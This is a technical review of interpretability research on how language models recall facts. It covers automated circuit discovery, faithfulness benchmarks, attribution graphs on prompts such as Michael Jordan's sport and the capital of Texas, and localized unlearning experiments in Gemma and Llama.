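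A hand-drawn circuit can also include superfluous edges, which lower the recall of a method that correctly omits them. If 2 of the analyst's 10 edges do nothing and method A rightly left them out, the true circuit has 11 edges and A's recall rises to 10/11, or 91 percent. A low score therefore doesn't show whether the method or the hand-drawn circuit is wrong. Researchers have to test the disputed edges individually to find out.

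### Automated discovery applied to facts

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the ACDC software to find circuits for factual recall. They had no hand-drawn list of edges to score the results against, so they used earlier hand analysis to help interpret them. They studied GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and TinyLlama, with facts from the collection Hernandez and colleagues had used for linear maps. They tested each edge by zero ablation and deleted it if this lowered the log probability of the correct answer by less than a threshold. Running ACDC on one kind of fact in GPT-2 Medium took one to two days.

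In the resulting circuits, they identified three types of head. Relation heads and mix heads correspond to the relation heads and mixed heads that Chughtai and colleagues had described. Mover heads, which carry information about the subject to the end of the prompt, resemble the subject heads in that earlier work. The mix heads mostly behaved like mover heads.

In GPT-2 Medium's circuit for "The official language of France is", L14H13 is a relation head whose output favours "language". L14H7 is a mover head that attends to "France", and its output already contains "French". Both heads feed into MLP layer 17, after which "French" is the top token at the end of the prompt.

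Yao and colleagues checked these roles mainly by projecting each head's output onto the vocabulary and by removing heads from the circuit to see which tokens became more likely. Without the mover head, the probabilities of "Italian", "English" and "Spanish" rose, so the circuit still produced languages but distinguished less sharply between them. Without the relation head, words such as "a" and "that" became more likely instead. Under the additive account, these results would be expected if one head supplies the country's associations and the other the category.

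An editing experiment also supports the role of mover heads. In one example, the mover head L15H3 copied "controller" from the subject before the edit. After a ROME edit changed the answer to "Intel", the same head carried "Intel" forward. The edited model also answered "Intel" to a question about Windows Server. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that edits may add a signal to the circuit without changing what it stores.

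These checks show that the heads behave like the types found by hand, but not that the circuits are complete or that their other edges belong there. The labels also came from earlier studies, so the researchers were looking for heads of these types and could easily have left a head that did something else unlabeled.

The circuits only partly match the order of events described by Geva and colleagues. Yao and colleagues accept that L14H7 extracts an attribute from the subject's position. But in their projections, the answer's rank improved gradually through the early and middle layers, which they contrast with extraction in later layers. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because layer 14 is in the second half of GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers.

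The graph can't show at which token position enrichment happens, because a single node represents each MLP layer's computation at every position, including both "France" and the end of the prompt. Yao and colleagues had to project the vectors at those two positions separately to see the difference. Conmy and colleagues had noted the same limitation on Docstring, where one head has different functions at different positions. An automated method has to split its nodes by position before anyone can compare its results with the central claim of the hand-traced account.

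Yao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits work on their own. They built each circuit from one set of facts, then counted how often the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens, on those facts and on a separate test set. The table shows results for the four factual relations in GPT-2 Medium and the average over all 14 kinds of knowledge, which include linguistic patterns and social biases.

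| Relation | Edges | Circuit, facts used to build it | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country of a landmark | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Language of a country | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Average of all 14 | – | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

Random circuits of the same size scored zero on every test set. Yao and colleagues suggest that the circuits sometimes beat the full model because the removed components had been adding noise. But a circuit may also score well by raising the scores of the same ten common languages for every country. The right language would often be in its top ten, even without the circuit encoding which language is spoken where. A random circuit wouldn't do this, so the random circuits' zero scores don't rule it out. Under either explanation,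 a circuit that gives the right answer far more often than the model isn't reproducing the model's behaviour.

Their use of zero ablation is another reason for caution, because zero ablation greatly lowered ACDC's agreement with the human circuit on IOI. Researchers have continued to use knowledge circuits. For instance, *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) uses them to analyse a form of hallucination, and cites work on how they change as a model continues training.

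### Faithfulness in place of a human circuit

Scoring by faithfulness avoids the need for an answer key. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a public benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed counterfactual prompts for patching, and a private test set. For a circuit C in a full model N, they define faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the answer to the original prompt and the answer to its counterfactual, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A circuit with f = 1 prefers the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

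Mueller and colleagues measure f for circuits of different sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges up to the whole model, and summarize the resulting curve with two scores. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. The two scores can disagree. If f is 1.5, the circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the model does, which improves the first score and worsens the second. They consider the first more useful for finding components that help with a task, and the second more useful for explaining everything the model does, including the effects of components that hurt.

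The benchmark's circuit tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The science questions require some knowledge, but they list the possible answers, unlike prompts such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Facts about cities, such as the continent Paris is on, appear only in a separate part of the benchmark, which tests whether a method can find which features of a vector encode a given variable.

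On average, the best method was a refinement of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients. It computes the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs, which reduces the error from treating the network as linear. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports further gains from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several methods. Another resampled the training prompts and discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, which produced especially low circuit-model distances.

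The main objection to faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues raise themselves, is that the measure and the counterfactual prompts largely define the task. If the counterfactual in IOI replaces a name with a random one, a circuit scores well by ranking the right name above a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. They also found, as one would expect, that methods did best when they used the same kind of ablation as the evaluation, so part of a high score comes from matching the test.

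A circuit can also have a high performance ratio while behaving unlike the model. In the shared task, the best ratio for IOI in GPT-2 small was 2.43, so averaged over circuit sizes, these circuits favored the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. When Conmy and colleagues had earlier optimized logit difference directly on IOI, some of their circuits reached a difference of over 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

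The circuit-model distance avoids this, but it no longer separates the leading methods on the best-known task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, most of them score 0.02 or 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Their scores can differ widely elsewhere. One shared-task method that scores whole paths through the network got 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 on IOI in Qwen-2.5.

### Models with planted circuits

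Researchers can also train a model to implement a circuit they have chosen. *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 small transformers trained this way. They are called semi-synthetic because training makes them implement a known program, whereas tracr writes the weights directly. On these models, ACDC identified the true circuits much better than one older pruning method, and about as well as edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

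The drawback is that these models are very small and each does only one task, whereas a language model uses the same components for many tasks. *InterpBench* argues that a method that fails on these models won't work on large ones either, but success on them is weaker evidence that a method will work on large models.

Mueller and colleagues included a planted IOI circuit in their benchmark, so their results show how well the two alternatives agree. The area under the curve in the last column means the same as before.

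| Method | Circuit-model distance, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Area under the curve, planted IOI circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual prompts | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations, counterfactual prompts | 0.03 | 0.81 |
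| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching gave nearly perfect circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores on the planted circuit. Attribution patching with mean ablation had a much worse distance than the other methods in the table but came second on the planted circuit. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing two different models. Mueller and colleagues also had to run exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and they note that measuring edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. But exact patching's area of 0.28 on the planted circuit is too far below 0.5 to look like noise. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.72, so the scores contained information about the circuit but had the wrong sign.

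The table in Arad and colleagues lists no planted-circuit score for any of the new methods, so it is unclear whether the methods' gains in faithfulness mean they find the true edges more often.

### Agents that may remember the answer

Claude could list the IOI heads from memory when Haklay and colleagues asked, so a score based on a published circuit is weaker evidence of discovery for a language-model agent than for a pruning algorithm. They also scrambled the agent's experimental results, which is a useful control because an agent that only recites what it has read would score the same.

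An agent that remembers which heads make up the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small would do well even on a private test set like the one in *MIB*. That set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data, which stops developers from fitting a circuit to particular prompts, but the circuit consists of the same heads whichever names the prompts use. A newly trained model with an unpublished planted circuit would be a better test.

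An agent could recite the three steps of factual recall without examining the model, and its answer would be broadly right for most models. Graders would learn more by asking for something that varies between checkpoints, such as the layer after which the vector at the "Jordan" token contains enough information for the model to name his sport.

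## Attribution graphs on factual prompts

ACDC and attribution patching return heads, layers and connections, but people still have to work out what each one does. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) approximated a model's MLP layers with millions of features that are easier to interpret, then computed how these features affect one another on a single prompt. They call the result an attribution graph. One of their prompts was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", so its graph can be compared directly with the hand-traced account.

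### Features in place of MLP layers

A transcoder is a small network trained to reproduce the output of an MLP layer from its input, using features of which only a few are active at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The activations of the features in layer l are

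a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))

where x(l) is the residual stream, E(l) is a learned matrix, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The reconstructed output of MLP layer l adds up what the features in all layers k up to l write to it:

m̂(l) = Σₖ D(k→l) a(k)

Each D is another learned matrix. Training reduces the squared difference between m̂(l) and the real MLP output, and penalizes active features. It uses no labels, such as which sport an athlete plays. People name the features afterwards, based on the texts that activate them and the tokens they promote.

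The researchers trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active. When the largest transcoder replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in 50 percent of test cases. The test included only cases that the original model got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out the easiest ones.

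To study one prompt, the researchers therefore add the remaining reconstruction error back as a constant and fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, though it may compute it differently.

### From features to a graph

With these quantities fixed, each feature has a linear effect on the input of every later feature. The edge from feature s to feature t is

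edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.6 to a "basketball" feature. The edge is 1.2. If another feature contributes −0.2 and the reconstruction error contributes 0.3, the total is 1.3, and the "basketball" feature is active if this exceeds its threshold. The 0.3 is a real part of the explanation, but nobody can interpret it. It appears in the graph as an error node, which has outgoing edges but no incoming ones.

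Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so an algorithm prunes it. The algorithm scores each node by its influence on the output along all paths and keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the total influence. Then it prunes the edges in a similar way. This usually leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges.

The method is a fixed procedure up to this point, but the pruned graph is still too large to read, so people label the features and group those with similar roles into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering algorithms for the grouping, but none could produce all the groups they needed.

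They then test the simplified graph by changing a supernode's features in the original model, often by reversing the sign of their activations, and observing the effect on other features and on the output. These tests are easier to pass than they seem. Attention stays fixed, and the graph and the test use the same weights, so a feature's direct effect on another is almost certain to match the graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard the indirect effects as the real test. They also usually try the intervention at several layers and report the layer with the largest effect.

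### The Jordan graph beside the hand-traced account

The 18-layer model gave "basketball" a probability of 65 percent. The graph has two main paths. One runs from the tokens "plays" and "sport" to features for sport and for "say a sport", which raise the logits of "basketball", "football" and other sports. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities to features for discussions of basketball, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

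**Joining the name.** A feature in layer 1 responds to the token pair "Michael Jordan". Layer 1 is the first layer where such a feature is possible, because this model has no MLP in layer 0. This is consistent with the Pythia circuit, where the first two attention layers joined the parts of the name. The graph takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't show why a head at "Jordan" attended to "Michael".

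Ameisen and colleagues report that a complex set of mechanisms seems to add information about Jordan at the "Jordan" token, and say that the Google DeepMind team had observed the same. They group these mechanisms into one supernode, which contains the pair feature, features that respond to "Michael", features for other celebrities, and features that also respond to unrelated things. One feature is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The graph is evidence for enrichment at the subject's last token, but it doesn't explain the lookup any better than the study of Pythia did.

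The attribution graph also can't show which range of layers performs the lookup. A cross-layer feature appears in the graph at the layer where it reads, although it may write to many later layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. If the model builds up the signal over several layers, as Ameisen and colleagues think possible, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate. Comparing its layer numbers with layers 2 to 6 in Pythia would be a mistake.

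**The relation.** The separate sport path is consistent with the additive account, in which the relation's words raise the logits of sports in general. Suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode strongly affected the logit of "basketball" but had a smaller effect on the other supernode. The researchers took this to confirm that the paths run in parallel.

Part of this independence follows from the design. The causal mask prevents "sport" from affecting features at "Jordan", which comes earlier. If "sport" makes a head at the end of the prompt attend to Jordan's name, as Geva and colleagues' version of the account proposes, suppressing the "sport" features should weaken that attention. These experiments can't detect such an effect because they hold attention weights fixed. The graph therefore supports the claim that the relation contributes to the answer, but it can't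 show whether the relation also guides extraction.

**Extraction.** The "Michael Jordan" supernode also has direct edges to the logit of "basketball". The information on these edges travels only through attention heads, which fits extraction by heads. The edges don't show whether the heads also store part of the fact, as some do in Geva and colleagues' version of the account. Each edge is a single number that combines what the feature writes with what the heads do with it, and it doesn't identify the heads.

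Sawant and Krejčí describe the example differently in their review, where they write that a feature for Jordan and one for sport may combine into "discussion about basketball". In the graph, the basketball features are on the path that starts from Jordan, and the sport path reaches the output separately.

The graph is partly independent of the hand-traced account it agrees with. The transcoder's training used no hypothesis about factual recall and did not require it to separate Jordan from sport. But the researchers knew the earlier studies when they labelled and grouped the features. They also used the Jordan prompt as an example while developing the method, so it was not a blind test.

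### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The hand-traced studies mostly used questions that require one fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied attribution graphs to a question that requires two. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could reach this answer by first identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or by using a memorized link between Dallas and Austin.

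The graph contains both routes. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote features for saying "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features, which promote "Austin" as well. The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped and labelled the features before they ran any interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

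In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the intermediate step, Texas, with California. They took California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger activations. A memorized link from Dallas to Austin would not produce "Sacramento", so the model must be able to use the state as an intermediate step. The experiment doesn't show how much the direct route contributes without intervention.

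Other models seem to work similarly. *ADAG* (2026) cites a study by Arora and colleagues that found a very similar two-step circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

In these graphs, an edge from an early-layer feature at "Jordan" to a late-layer feature at "of" can pass through an attention head in any layer between them, so an early node doesn't imply that information moved to the end of the prompt early. Lindsey and colleagues observe that pruned graphs often keep nodes from all layers at the last token but only from early layers at earlier tokens. They think this suggests that attention often fetches information early, but the observation may also be consistent with Geva and colleagues' finding that extraction happens mostly in the upper layers.

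### Names the model does not know

Claude 3.5 Haiku is trained to answer questions as an assistant, and this adds a step that the hand-traced account lacks. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "Basketball", and the graph again has one path from Jordan's name and another from the word "sport". When asked about the unknown Michael Batkin, it apologizes and says it can't find such a person. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", presumably because the sentence calls for some sport.

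According to Lindsey and colleagues, "can't answer" features are active by default in the chat format. Jordan's name activates features for known entities and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model named seemingly random sports, including chess. When they suppressed these features for Jordan, the model sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical". However, activating the "unknown name" features for Jordan wasn't enough to produce a refusal, and the interventions generally had to be strong, so the circuit they describe is incomplete.

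The same mechanism may explain some wrong answers. When asked for a paper by AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he didn't write. Some of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led the model to decline to answer. Apparently, the name was familiar enough to activate these features even though the model couldn't recall a paper he wrote.

An automated method applied to a chat model could return components that control whether the model answers at all. The hand-traced account omits these components because its experiments mostly used plain sentences that the models completed correctly, so it would be unfair to count them as errors.

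### How much of a model the graphs explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. The normalized reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent for the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model and 21.7 percent for the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On unusual prompts, the error nodes can hide almost everything. When Ameisen and colleagues tried a deliberately garbled request for malware, they couldn't trace the refusal to the words that caused it.

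They also measured how well the graphs predict interventions. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. In a broader test, they made the same change in the original model and in its corrected replacement. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a path with many steps is less reliable than a direct edge.

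Researchers have since tried to reduce the manual work. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) released open tools for building the graphs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses Gemma-2-2B and a public transcoder with about 2.5 million features. To help interpret the features, a language model writes four or five variants of a prompt such as the Dallas question, keeping the structure but changing the names. *ADAG* automates both the grouping and the descriptions, and uses questions about state capitals as a test because people had already interpreted that circuit by hand. This test has the same weakness as scoring ACDC against published circuits.

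### Tracing the attention

Because the graphs hold attention fixed, they leave out more than the role of the relation. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the original graph showed that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how the model identified B as correct.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is

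score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where x(q) is the residual stream at the position that attends, x(k) is the one at the position it attends to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If each vector is written as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. Researchers can then list the pairs that raised or lowered it. This explains the score at one position but not fully the attention weight, which also depends on the scores at the other positions.

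Kamath and colleagues also needed to know which heads carry each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They therefore switched to sparse autoencoders, which break the residual stream into features at every layer. Each edge then spans one layer, and they can divide it among that layer's heads. But effects through MLP layers are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied.

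In the multiple-choice example, certain heads attended to the option with "correct answer" features. These features seemed to come from the year 1945 and the words about the end of the war, but error nodes hid the details. How the model recalled the date remained unexplained.

Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" One set of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was correct, and another set did so when it was incorrect. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They had expected the model to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this. Checking a stated fact may therefore use a different mechanism from recalling it.

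None of their case studies is an open factual prompt like the one about Jordan, so they don't show whether "sport" makes a head attend to his name. Two other approaches could help answer that. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides a head's score into contributions from interpretable features and reports how much of the score remains unexplained.

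### Recalling features or combining them

Attribution graphs represent a fact as a connection between features, such as one from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball". The philosophy paper *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this example to illustrate how connected features lead to an answer, but notes that the graphs only approximate the model.

Beckmann (2026) distinguishes feature combination from feature recall in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*. In combination, several inputs produce one output, as when a network detects a circle from its edges. In recall, one input retrieves stored associations. His idealized example places both in a single MLP layer, where the first matrix combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a feature for the person and the second retrieves his sport and team. The Google DeepMind team tested a similar single-step lookup in Pythia and found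 evidence against it. Beckmann's distinction doesn't depend on this example, since combination and recall could also happen in different layers.

The difficulty, as he points out, is that any matrix multiplication fits both descriptions. Each output is a weighted combination of the inputs, but the whole output vector is also a sum of stored vectors, each scaled by one input. He accepts that the distinction may be only a way of looking at the computation, but also proposes a test that could make it empirical. For an output feature k, the connectivity ratio is

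CR(k) = maxᵢ |w(i,k)| / Σᵢ |w(i,k)|

where w(i,k) is the weight from input feature i. If the weights are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the ratio is 0.90, which suggests recall. Three equal weights give 0.33, which suggests combination. Beckmann hasn't applied the test to a trained model.

The ratio could misclassify his own example. A "plays basketball" feature should receive a connection from every basketball player the model knows. With 500 players and equal weights, the ratio would be 0.002, which suggests combination even though each player's name alone is enough to retrieve the sport. Counting only the features active on one prompt, as an attribution graph does, would avoid this. But Ameisen and colleagues found several related features for Jordan on a single prompt, so the ratio would still depend on whether someone had first grouped them.

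## Hand-picked lookup layers against automated choices in Gemma and Llama

Researchers who score an automated method against a hand-traced account assume that the account is right. *Mechanistic Unlearning*, by Phillip Guo, Aaquib Syed and three colleagues, tests both by using them to choose which weights to edit. The team picked the lookup layers of three models by hand and let automated methods choose components in the same models. They then trained only the chosen weights to forget or change a set of facts, reasoning that a fact should be hard to recover afterwards if those weights are its source. Facts were harder to recover after training the hand-picked layers than after training the automated choices. The team released the study in 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025 with the same main conclusions.

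Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer gives out certain information, such as private or hazardous facts, but keeps the rest of its knowledge. The team used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, which have 28, 42 and 32 layers. They chose these over the smaller Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 because larger models can answer the same question in more formats, including multiple choice, and have general abilities that an edit might damage.

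The team calls the automated methods output tracing because they score a component only by its effect on the model's output. The alternative divides the computation into steps with a predictable intermediate state, such as a vector at "Jordan" that encodes basketball, and then looks for the components that produce this state. The team expected output tracing to favour the extraction components over the lookup. Many facts share the extraction components, which act strongly on the output, whereas the lookup is spread across several layers.

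### Picking the layers by hand

For athletes, the team used data on 1,567 athletes in three sports from the Google DeepMind study of Pythia. They trained linear probes to predict the sport after each layer and hand-picked the MLP layers where accuracy rose quickly. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models.

Unlike in Pythia, some attention heads after layer 2 in the newer models also affected how the sport was encoded. The team left these heads out because they might have other roles, such as joining the parts of a name, and because earlier studies had found that MLP layers do most of the enrichment. The hand-picked layers may therefore miss part of the lookup.

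CounterFact has too many different answers for a probe to classify, so the team used two rounds of path patching instead. In the first round, they patched the direct path from each attention head and MLP layer to the output and measured the change in the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. They defined the extraction mechanism as the components with large effects. In the second round, they patched the paths from MLP layers to this mechanism and kept every MLP layer that changed the logit difference by more than 0.02.

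Both rounds measure an effect on the output, so for CounterFact the hand analysis is also a form of output tracing, but the second round counts only effects that pass through the extraction mechanism. A program could apply the same two rounds and threshold without a person, and it could also look for the steepest rise in a probe's accuracy. The study therefore compares two criteria for choosing components more than it compares people with algorithms. The human contribution was the idea that recall has a lookup step and an extraction step.

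### Rivals and controls

The team compared the hand analysis with two automated methods, causal tracing and attribution patching. Each method had one version that could choose any component and another limited to MLP layers. A component here is either one of an attention head's query, key, value or output matrices, or one of the three matrices in an MLP layer. The team set each method's threshold so that it selected as many parameters as the hand analysis had.

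Two of the four controls trained the same number of parameters, picked at random either from all components or from MLP layers only. Of the other two, one trained every MLP layer and the other trained the whole model. The MLP controls test whether an edit lasts better just because it changes MLP layers, and the whole-model control tests whether localization helps at all.

After choosing the components, the team trained them by gradient descent on

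L = λ₁L(forget) + λ₂L(retain) + λ₃L(text)

where the first term penalizes the old answer or rewards a new one, the second preserves the facts that should stay, the third preserves performance on ordinary text, and the λs are weights. This gives every method the same kind of update.

The team tuned the learning rate only for causal tracing, the hand-picked layers and the whole model. Attribution patching and the random components used causal tracing's settings, and the all-MLP control used the whole model's. Some of these three might have done better with their own settings. The team kept its robustness tests out of the search, so it didn't tune any method to pass them.

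### What the automated methods selected

On the athletes, attribution patching gave its highest scores to later MLP layers in all three models. Causal tracing also favoured later layers in Gemma-7B, but it picked out some of the early lookup layers in the other two models, especially in Gemma-2-9B. On CounterFact, causal tracing picked out lookup layers only in Gemma-2-9B.

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find their early site, at the subject, but their heat maps kept token positions separate and also showed a late site, at the end of the prompt. Choosing which weights to train can't separate positions, because an MLP layer uses the same weights at every token. A score for the whole layer may then reflect its effect at the end of the prompt more than at the subject, which could explain why causal tracing scores late layers higher here.

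The team measured the overlap for an edit of 16 CounterFact facts. The table gives the share of each mechanism's parameters that each method selected.

| Method | Extraction heads | Extraction MLPs | Lookup MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 50.0% | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Causal tracing | 30.0% | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| Hand-picked layers | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Attribution patching fits the team's expectation, since it selected far more of the extraction MLPs than of the lookup MLPs, but causal tracing doesn't, since it selected a slightly larger share of the lookup MLPs than of the extraction MLPs. The hand-picked layers contain about 1.13 billion parameters. Picking that many at random from a model with 8 or 9 billion would cover roughly an eighth of the lookup MLPs. Attribution patching covered a little less than that, and causal tracing covered almost three times as much.

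These percentages are coarse because the parameter counts divide into only 11 equal blocks of lookup weights. Attribution patching selected one of these blocks and causal tracing selected four, so one more block would have doubled attribution patching's share.

The 100 percent in the last row is true by definition, because the hand analysis defined what counts as lookup. The team acknowledge this and say the comparison evaluates only the automated methods. But any error in the hand analysis would also distort the automated methods' percentages, as it does with hand-drawn circuits.

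A second measurement was meant to show which mechanism each edit changes. The team trained a mask that sets about six million weights to zero and counted how many were in each component. For attribution patching, the mask removed 0.14 percent of the extraction-MLP weights and 0.12 percent of the lookup weights. For causal tracing, the figures were 0.15 and 0.13 percent. The team concluded that output tracing affects extraction more than lookup, but the differences are small, and causal tracing's mask removed only 0.11 percent of the extraction-head weights.

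The result for attribution patching also changes if the comparison includes only the weights that the mask could reach. Training removed 1.35 percent of the reachable lookup weights, all of which were in a single block, more than five times the 0.24 percent it removed from the reachable extraction-MLP weights.

### Forgetting basketball

In one task, the team trained the model to forget the sport of every basketball player in the dataset but remember the other athletes' sports. They tested it with the original prompt and with multiple-choice questions that offered football, baseball, basketball and golf. They also used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to check for general damage. The table shows accuracy, which should be low in the first two columns of figures and high in the last two.

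| Weights trained | Basketball players, original prompt | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked layers | 0.002 | 0.110 | 0.995 | 0.613 |
| Causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.849 | 0.998 | 0.611 |
| Attribution patching | 0.000 | 0.767 | 1.000 | 0.602 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.822 | 0.980 | 0.612 |
| All MLP layers | 0.000 | 0.279 | 0.994 | 0.606 |
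| Whole model | 0.000 | 0.196 | 0.985 | 0.595 |

After training the components that attribution patching selected, the model never completed the original sentence correctly for a basketball player, but it still chose "basketball" from the list 77 percent of the time. The edit changed how the model answers one kind of prompt and left most of the knowledge usable. When the hand-picked layers were trained instead, the change carried over to the list format.

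The comparison with causal tracing is harder to interpret because that edit was incomplete, and the model still gave the right sport for a fifth of the players on the original prompt. Editing random components barely changed the model, perhaps because it used causal tracing's learning rate, so the multiple-choice score for that edit mostly reflects a model that could still recall the facts.

The whole-model and all-MLP controls did far better than either automated method. Whole-model training scored 0.196 on multiple choice, not far from the 0.110 for the hand-picked layers, but reduced accuracy on other athletes and on MMLU slightly more. The table gives one number per entry, without error ranges or the model's name. These results are good evidence that the automated choices were poor places to train, but weaker evidence that the hand-picked layers are better than no localization.

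A low score can also overstate how much the model forgot. Random guessing among the four options would score 0.25, so a score of 0.110 means the model chooses "basketball" for these players less often than random guessing would. It may now associate them with another sport, or it may have become less likely to choose "basketball" for anyone. This task can't easily distinguish the two because every forgotten answer is "basketball".

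A related task changed the sport of every athlete in one chosen sport to golf. Most methods did about equally well on this task, and the hand-picked layers were only slightly better on multiple choice.

The strongest result in favour of the hand-picked layers comes from a stricter test, editing selected athletes. The team took 16 or 64 athletes from all three sports and reassigned each to one of the two wrong sports. Suppressing a single word can't solve this task, because each sport is still the right answer for many other athletes. On multiple-choice questions, edits to the hand-picked layers beat the other methods by over 40 percent at producing the new sport, and the team describe them as the only edits that generalized meaningfully.

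On CounterFact too, edits to the hand-picked layers held up best on multiple-choice questions and altered fewer answers about similar subjects. They also did best on paraphrases, except when the team edited 64 facts in four successive batches. In that case, edits to random components matched or beat them.

An earlier workshop paper from the same team, *Robust Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), found that automated choices need smaller edits but give much less robust unlearning. The masking experiments in the later study gave the same result. With causal tracing or attribution patching, the team could remove the basketball answers on the original prompt by zeroing fewer weights. But the change carried over to multiple choice only with the hand-picked layers, so a small edit is poor evidence that a method has found the source of a fact.

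### Relearning from half of the facts

An edit can hide a fact without removing it. To check for this, the team split the edited athletes into two halves, retrained the model on the true sports of one half, and tested it on the other. One athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, so any recovery on the second half suggests that the model had kept the information.

Retraining recovered as much as 63 percent of the forgotten facts after edits placed by causal tracing, but about 20 percent after edits to the hand-picked layers. Guessing would give one third, so only the first figure is well above chance.

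These figures apply only to the task with selected athletes. When the team had edited a whole sport, retraining restored every answer regardless of which weights they had trained, because a model that relearns "basketball" for half of the players can apply it to the rest. On CounterFact, no method recovered more than 7 percent, so the test was too weak to distinguish the methods.

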